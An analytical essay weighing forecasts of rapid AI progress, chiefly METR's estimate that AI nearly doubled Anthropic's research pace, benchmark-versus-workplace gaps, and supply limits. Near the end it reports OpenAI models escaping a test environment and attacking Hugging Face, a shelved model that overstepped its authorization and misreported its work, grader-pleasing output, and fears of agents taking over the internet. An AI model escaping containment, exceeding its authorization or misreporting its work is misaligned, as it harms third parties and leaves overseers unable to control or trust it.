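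Leaders can also be sincerely wrong. A person surrounded by early adopters can easily underestimate how long everyone else will take to adopt a tool. Amodei introduced his forecast about code with "what we are finding", and Anthropic's engineers were among the first to use Claude Code.

The same position gives leaders knowledge that outsiders lack. If OpenAI did solve the Navier–Stokes problem, it did so with a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI said it based its prediction of small discoveries in 2026 on what its research progress seemed to show. Amodei predicted that AI would write nearly all code when it had only recently written a few percent of Anthropic's. He was months too early, but someone who had expected slow growth from that starting point would have been further off.

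If private knowledge explains the company leaders' confidence, their forecasts should be most accurate about their own models and no better than other people's about jobs, medicine or traffic. Their record so far fits this pattern. Sales talk would make them optimistic on every subject, but it would not by itself make their forecasts about code and mathematics more accurate than outsiders' forecasts. However, software also spreads faster than cars or medicines, which would produce the same pattern even if the leaders had no private knowledge.

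Leaders' private actions are better evidence of whether they believe their forecasts than their public statements. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta around agents that weren't ready, and OpenAI fell nearly 20 percent short of a revenue outlook prepared for internal use. Leaders who were only trying to impress investors would be unlikely to make such expensive mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has left OpenAI, predicts dates as early as those given by people who still work there.

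Leaders' incentives are easier to see in how they respond to a missed forecast. Greenblatt was troubled more by Amodei's claim that his forecast had come true than by the forecast itself. He advised readers to trust precise figures in official documents over remarks on stage. Anthropic later published a lower figure than its leaders had been giving and explained what it had counted, which supports his advice.

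Greenblatt also wants company leaders to make more predictions for the next 3 to 12 months, with clear thresholds. If they recorded numerical probabilities before each new model came out, and outside forecasters answered the same questions, the results would show how much the leaders' private knowledge improves their forecasts, and whether events they call 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. Amodei gave one such probability in March 2025, when he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would exist within two to four years, which means by March 2029.

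## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Most forecasters who expect AI to match top experts in 2027 assume that AI will keep making AI research faster. If it does, forecasts that extend a steady trend give dates that are too late. If AI's help soon stops growing, the 2027 dates are probably too early. The best outside evidence is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, which found a large speedup but could not show whether it will continue.

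### How one measurement gives three dates

Suppose AI that can do all AI research is four years away at the pace Anthropic maintained until October 2025. It would arrive in November 2030. At 1.9 times that pace, METR's estimate for the past year, it would arrive in December 2028. If the pace also doubles every year from now on, it would arrive in February 2028.

| Distance at the old pace | Old pace | 1.9 times the old pace | 1.9 times, doubling every year |
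|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | November 2028 | November 2027 | August 2027 |
| Four years | November 2030 | December 2028 | February 2028 |
| Eight years | November 2034 | January 2031 | October 2028 |

Nobody knows how much more progress is needed, and the more is needed, the more the choice of trend matters. The dates differ by at most 15 months if two years of progress are needed, but by six years if eight are needed.

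### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They relied on Anthropic's records and did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

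The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, it got results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also got a lower figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

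Most of the METR team, who had seen evidence beyond the index, estimated that the pace for well-specified tasks was "around twice" the old one, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

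Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that such a jump might have occurred because Anthropic used more computing power for Mythos than its usual trend would predict, in which case later models would improve more slowly again. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it found that the newer models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

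Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If so, part of the speedup would be a return to normal. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

The result was higher than some informed people had expected. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI progress also depends on adding chips. METR therefore thought a marked speedup would be surprising, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A surprise of that size is a reason to revise forecasts and recheck the measurement.

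### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The old pace is 1, so the acceleration is the 0.9 above it. The pace due to AI alone is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72, or about 1.7 times the old pace

Other causes account for the remaining 0.18. Hiring may be one of them, and an Anthropic researcher called it probably the biggest factor in the speedup. The same calculation gives 1.24 for AI alone if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. None of these figures includes the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

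The 80 percent is the weakest number in the study because it is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the question. METR also thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during 2026. A self-reinforcing process would produce such growth, but most of METR's evidence for it is secret.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast training methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap"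 for going faster.

METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. But there is little sign that Anthropic softened the conclusion, because METR's estimate is higher than what the company had told the public in August.

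### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic was growing less certain about the risks from autonomous AI.

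In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, though it put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate then rose to 1.7 with Haiku 5.5 and to 1.9 in METR's study. These three estimates cover overlapping periods, and some of the increase comes from adding unreleased models to the data, so they don't show that the speedup is rising steeply.

The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters partly because Anthropic has promised to act at certain thresholds. After reading the study and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early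 warning threshold.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach about 68 percent in June 2027 and 93 percent in December 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation is similar, with Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of the year.

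The index has two weaknesses as evidence of acceleration. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so mistakes about who led a project would distort the score. The index also doesn't measure whether projects finish sooner. It would be 25 percent if Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's projects, even if they took as long as they did when people led them.

Anthropic staff give much higher figures for their own speed. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

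METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May. METR (2026) wrote that the survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that the company had looked mainly at full automation and missed the possibility that research could speed up a lot before it was fully automated.

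Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported in the spring would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would value its AI no more and no less than having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The article calls this very unlikely.

Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as before. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. But Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful as before, which Anthropic doubts, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

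Other companies have published less that bears directly on the speed of their research. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its automated researcher, but that could be true whether AI has sped up its research a little or a lot. METR's study is evidence about only one company, Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others in using AI for research.

### The feedback strength that separates a speedup from a takeoff

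Better AI makes research faster, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple model can show which effect wins. Let one step be the progress Anthropic made in a year at its old pace. Each step uses up easy ideas, so the next one needs more research. Before October 2025, Anthropic added chips and staff just fast enough to make up for this, and its pace stayed level. Now suppose AI makes up for a fraction *r* of the extra difficulty, because each step also produces a better research assistant. Then

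growth rate of the pace = k − (1 − r) × k × v

Here *v* is the pace of progress relative to the old pace, and *k* is the growth in chips and staff that used to keep the pace steady. The first term is the boost from new chips and staff. The second is the extra difficulty that AI doesn't offset, which builds up faster when progress is faster.

If *r* is below 1, the two terms eventually balance, and the pace levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) steps a year. With *r* at 0.5, AI offsets half of the added difficulty, so the same growth in chips and staff produces two steps a year instead of one. This speedup happens once, but the higher pace lasts as long as chips and staff keep growing at the same rate. If their growth rate halved, the pace would fall back to one step a year.

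At *r* = 1, AI offsets all of the extra difficulty, and progress keeps speeding up as long as Anthropic adds chips and staff. Above 1, each advance makes the next one easier overall, so progress would accelerate even without more chips.

The table compares three values of *r*. For each one, *k* is the value that raises the pace from 1 in October 2025 to 1.72 in October 2026. This increase is the part of the speedup due to AI, according to METR's figures.

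| Feedback strength *r* | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 | Grows 1.7-fold every year |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 16 | Becomes infinite in early 2029 |

An infinite pace is impossible, so if *r* is 1.5, something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration before then. All three cases are identical in October 2026, so METR's estimate is equally consistent with a speedup that is almost over and one that has just begun.

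Cunningham and co-authors calculated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, which means *r* is below 1 in the model. Ramez Naam also questioned the loop's strength in September 2026. METR's later finding doesn't refute them, because weak feedback can also nearly double the pace. But *r* might not stay below 1. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only "signs of life" in autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. If those contributions become common, AI could offset much more of the difficulty.

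### Waiting for chips and experiments

The strongest reason to expect the feedback to weaken is that AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. This would also explain why staff can feel 12 times as productive while Anthropic's models improve only about twice as fast.

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then becomes

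1 / (1 − s + s/12)

times as fast. For this to equal 1.7, *s* has to be about 45 percent. The other 55 percent might be time spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. If AI then made the first part instantaneous, the whole process would still be only 1.8 times as fast as before. Nearly all the benefit from faster coding would already have arrived.

To make research three times as fast, AI would also have to cut the slow part by about 40 percent. It could choose better experiments, so that researchers need fewer, or find ways to test ideas on smaller models. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on AI getting better at this kind of judgement.

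Faster coding can even make chips scarcer. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Each experiment needs computing time, so if Anthropic's supply of chips grows more slowly than the number of experiments its researchers want to run, projects will wait longer for chips.

METR looked for such limits in chips for training and experiments, the supply of data and the scope for better methods. It saw no evidence of significant ones that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it learned more and wasn't confident in its final view. Finding no bottleneck also doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because in the model progress can continue at twice the old pace without accelerating further.

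Naam objected in November that AI does much worse on real research than on tests, but he gives little evidence about Anthropic in particular. His figures come mostly from OpenAI and Google because he considers the data Anthropic has released less detailed than OpenAI's.

### How to find out

The easiest way to test whether feedback is weak or strong is to repeat METR's measurement in autumn 2027. In the model, the pace due to AI would then be about 1.9 with weak feedback and 3 or more with strong feedback. METR's current method may not be precise enough to tell these apart, because its confidence interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A second year of data would narrow the interval, provided Anthropic again shared scores for unreleased models and the dates its staff began using them.

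The tests may not measure progress accurately by then. Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on the company's benchmarks, so an index built on those benchmarks could show progress slowing down when it was speeding up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

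Anthropic could estimate the feedback strength, *r*, more directly. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with a year-old one, give every team the same number of chips, and compare how long they took to reach the same improvement. That would show how many times as fast research becomes with each new generation. Anthropic would also need to use its past experiments to work out how many times as much research each successive improvement requires. *r* is the logarithm of the first number divided by the logarithm of the second. If a generation made research 1.3 times as fast but the next improvement took 1.5 times as much work, *r* would be about 0.65.

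Outsiders can't do this calculation, because the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's study includes the estimates of progress in training methods. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. A range for *r* in that analysis would be more useful for judging the 2027 forecasts than another figure for Anthropic's current speed.

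## Do test results carry over to real work?

Most of the evidence that AI is advancing quickly comes from tests, including the index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic. But predictions about jobs and growth depend on what AI can do at work. OpenAI's records suggest that the tasks its agents can complete without help are much shorter in real research than in METR's tests. AI has increased the amount of code software developers produce far more than the number of products they finish.

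### METR's time horizons since 2023

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues started measuring time horizons by timing skilled people on two existing collections of programming and machine-learning tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that it thought would take a person at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

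| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
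| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered recent results by up to 20 percent.

The intervals widen because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs such tasks to put an upper limit on a model's ability. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but still thought her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low.

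The horizon grew twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, in almost a year, doubling about every three months. Given the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time could be from two to five months.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This explains some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and early 2025, but not the growth since then.

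The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizon. *WeirdML time horizons* applied the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems, using language models to estimate how long people would take. It gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. But it found a similar growth rate, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months, so the growth rate seems more dependable than the horizon's length.

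METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The tests still give a rough upper limit on what a model can do at work, because a model that can't do a clearly defined eight-hour task is unlikely to manage a vague one of the same length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers.

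In November Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

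Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found something similar. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers to estimate that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Judging by test scores, agents should succeed as often on tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, and Naam says the gap is growing.

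The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. The table also shows the horizons from fitting a METR-style curve to those shares, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
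| Estimated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This rough calculation gives the same 16 minutes as Naam's, although he also adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. It also supports his claim that the 80 percent horizon has grown slowly. But the 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months. That rate, one doubling every five months, is only a little slower than METR's trend, so the gap is widening slowly at the 50 percent success rate but quickly at 80 percent.

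The 50 percent estimate is the more reliable of the two, because the October success rates are close to 50 percent and far from 80 percent. Google has published figures for only one period, so we can't tell from them whether its gap is growing.

The 33-fold gap is also less certain than the 16-minute figure. The test-based length of almost nine hours is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's capability index. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80 percent horizon on Naam's METR chart, at four hours, or 15 times the OpenAI figure. METR's human times also represent a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume specialists, the gap could shrink to about threefold.

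Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they give agents harder work as the models improve, success rates will understate the improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may instead explain part of the gain.

Success without help is a strict standard, since a new employee would also ask questions. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent success rate without help would correspond to at least 70 percent when help is allowed.

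OpenAI says its "research intern" can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but under human direction. According to the company's November figures, agents working alone fail most tasks of even half a day.

The agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 72 percent at answering technical questions. They succeeded only 29 percent of the time at building environments for training and testing models, and 25 percent on code that runs finished models. A research project needs all of these, so an agent that is excellent at monitoring still leaves people with much of the work.

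OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In another poll, of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months to keep the agents. An agent that often fails can still save time if users can quickly spot and discard its failures.

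### More code, but not as many more products

He and co-authors studied 802 developers and found that their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. But developers can also increase this number by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a 180 percent increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

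OpenAI's data show a similar contrast. Between May and October, the time agents spent working for each researcher rose elevenfold. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal capability index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, and models that benefited from the autumn's research may not be finished yet. Still, these figures don't suggest that progress has risen in proportion to the agents' working time.

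Measuring the time saved has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers now often run several agents at once, which makes it difficult to tell how long any one task took.

### Where the gains get lost

Test designers specify an agent's task in advance, but in an office the request may be vague or change halfway through. Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. It is also good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user asked for.

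The agent must then avoid serious mistakes until the job is done, which is the problem that made Karpathy cautious about agents. Suppose an eight-hour task consists of 480 one-minute steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, and the agent makes one in every 700 steps. Its chance of finishing correctly is

(1 − 1/700)^480 ≈ 0.50

This agent gets 99.86 percent of its steps right, but it has only a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. A task that fills a 40-hour week takes 2,400 steps, and the agent's chance of completing it is 3 percent.

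| Uncorrected mistakes | Chance of completing eight hours | Chance of completing 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 700 steps | 50% | 3% |
| 1 in 7,000 steps | 93% | 71% |
| 1 in 48,000 steps | 99% | 95% |

The agent must make about 69 times fewer uncorrected mistakes to go from 50 to 99 percent reliability on the same eight-hour task. Better models are one way to reduce uncorrected mistakes, and automatic checks are another. Checks that catch nine mistakes in ten would be enough to move the agent from the first row to the second.

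But compounding errors don't fully explain OpenAI's results. With a constant error rate, the 50 percent horizon would be about three times the 80 percent horizon, but in the October estimates it is eight times as long. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for reasons other than the number of steps, such as unclear instructions or missing context.

People also have to review the work. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a popular coding test, because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's conventions.

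Suppose a programmer needs four hours to make a change by hand and one hour to review an agent's version. If half the agent's versions are unusable and the programmer makes those changes by hand, the average change takes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours, which saves only a quarter of the programmer's time.

Even good code doesn't reach customers sooner if a company keeps its old schedule. A team that finishes its work in two days instead of ten will still wait for a monthly security review. Managers have to change such procedures and decide what the programmers should do with the time they save.

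Finally, extra output is valuable only if people want it. Demirer and his colleagues found more software releases but no matching rise in downloads, which may mean that much of the additional software added little value. Alternatively, users may need more time to find new products, in which case downloads will catch up later.

### Adoption and earnings

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from about 4 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. It then began asking about AI in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing and accounts, and about 18 percent said yes. The jump between the two series comes mostly from the change in wording.

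The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half by about spring 2031. Adoption could speed up, as it often does once a technology is established. But the survey counts a firm as a user even if only one employee uses AI occasionally.

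In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 percent. The question didn't measure the size of the effect, so companies that already benefited may now benefit more. Still, the unchanged share suggests that many companies have adopted agents without yet profiting from them.

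### Which predictions this affects

The gap between test results and real work is a strong reason to doubt predictions of rapid economy-wide change, such as Amodei's prediction of 10 to 20 percent unemployment by 2030 and OpenAI's of double-digit economic growth. For these to come true, companies would have to adopt AI much faster and turn far more of its output into products that people buy. AI's need for human help is a weaker reason to doubt the unemployment forecast, because an office worker who can supervise four agents might replace several colleagues. At peak times, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once.

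Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI also looks less secure, because such a system must work alone for days or weeks. If the 50 percent horizon in OpenAI's data keeps doubling every five months, it will reach two working weeks in about December 2028, half a year after Amodei's window ends. At the much slower rate estimated for 80 percent success, reaching two weeks would take until about 2039. The 2039 date is very uncertain, but the gap between the two dates shows that the timing depends heavily on how reliable "powerful AI" must be.

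OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is in a similar position. If the 50 percent trend continues, agents would by then complete, without help, half of the research tasks that take a person about three working days. That would help any research team, but a researcher who works alone also has to choose the projects. OpenAI's staff still attribute nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models to people, although some who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. Clark's estimate of a 30 percent chance that AI will build its successor by 2027 is harder to defend, because it allows for no human help.

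Unreliability affects predictions of scientific discoveries much less, especially in mathematics. A company can run many attempts at a proof, discard the failures and publish the one that passes a computer check. If each attempt independently had a 35 percent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success almost 99 percent of the time. An employer who needs every invoice to be right can't use an agent this way.

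## Could supply limits or deliberate pauses delay the dates?

Most forecasts of human-level AI by 2028 assume that AI companies will get the chips and electricity they need and will go as fast as they can, but either assumption could be wrong. Shortages probably won't delay the earliest dates much, because the main limits on computing power are not expected to slow its growth until about 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026, but the delays so far probably amount to weeks. Amodei has argued for taking an extra year or two.

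### Memory chips, electricity and computing power

The South Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix expects the current memory shortage to last through 2030. AI processors need very fast memory beside them, because a processor has to read billions of the model's numbers for each word it produces. Nvidia therefore can't sell more AI processors than it can get memory for. But memory output can still grow every year during a shortage, and AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for it. SK Hynix also gains if customers expect a shortage, because they will then sign longer contracts at higher prices.

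Electricity is harder to buy quickly. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but it may wait longer for a grid connection if the utility has to build power lines and substations first. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that supply limits would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chips. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post about extending METR's trend, cites Epoch's limits as a reason that growth in computing power might slow around 2030, though it also predicts that AI will speed up research.

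Slower growth in computing power would not slow progress by the same proportion, because training methods would still improve. In Forethought's 2025 estimate, computing power supplies four of the next seven tenfold increases in effective compute, and better methods supply three. Suppose computing power grew half as fast, for example by doubling every year instead of quadrupling, and methods improved as before. The pace of progress would be

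(4/2 + 3) / 7 = 5/7

of what it was, so each remaining year of progress would take 1.4 years. The table applies this to three milestones, counting from January 2027.

| Progress still needed, at the present pace | No slowdown | Slower growth from 2027 | Slower growth from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | January 2028 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| Four years | January 2031 | August 2032 | May 2031 |
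| Eight years | January 2035 | March 2038 | January 2037 |

A slowdown that starts in 2030 can't affect a forecast for 2027 or 2028. It matters much more for forecasts of AGI in the 2030s, and could push a 2034 forecast well past that year. The real delay would probably be longer than the table shows, because researchers also need chips to find better methods.

A chip shortage could slow progress sooner if recent progress has depended on chips for experiments. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says METR ruled out "more computing power" as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. He thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, AI caused less of the acceleration, and Anthropic would lose some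 of its added speed if it ran short of chips.

Data could also run short. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress often think AI will need data from fields outside AI research before it can match experts in them. If so, an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still take years to become good at everything else. METR studied only the speed of AI research, so its results can't settle this question.

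### What OpenAI paused and what it has restarted

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then delayed some of its most advanced work. According to a Bulgarian news report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

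That month Altman said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

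OpenAI has since cut off the models' internet access and resumed training. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited a few extra weeks but got a better model; OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

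Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. METR's estimate that the pace nearly doubled covers those months, so the pause can't have slowed the company much. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini Neon were both in use, and thezvi reported that early reviews of Neon were very good.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wants to slow down now mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in its own development. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a similar group of agents could be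 able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed limiting the rate of AI progress, but not stopping the training of models. His plan would first put independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on the limits, and democratic governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that rival companies would need government support for some of this coordination because it is legally difficult.

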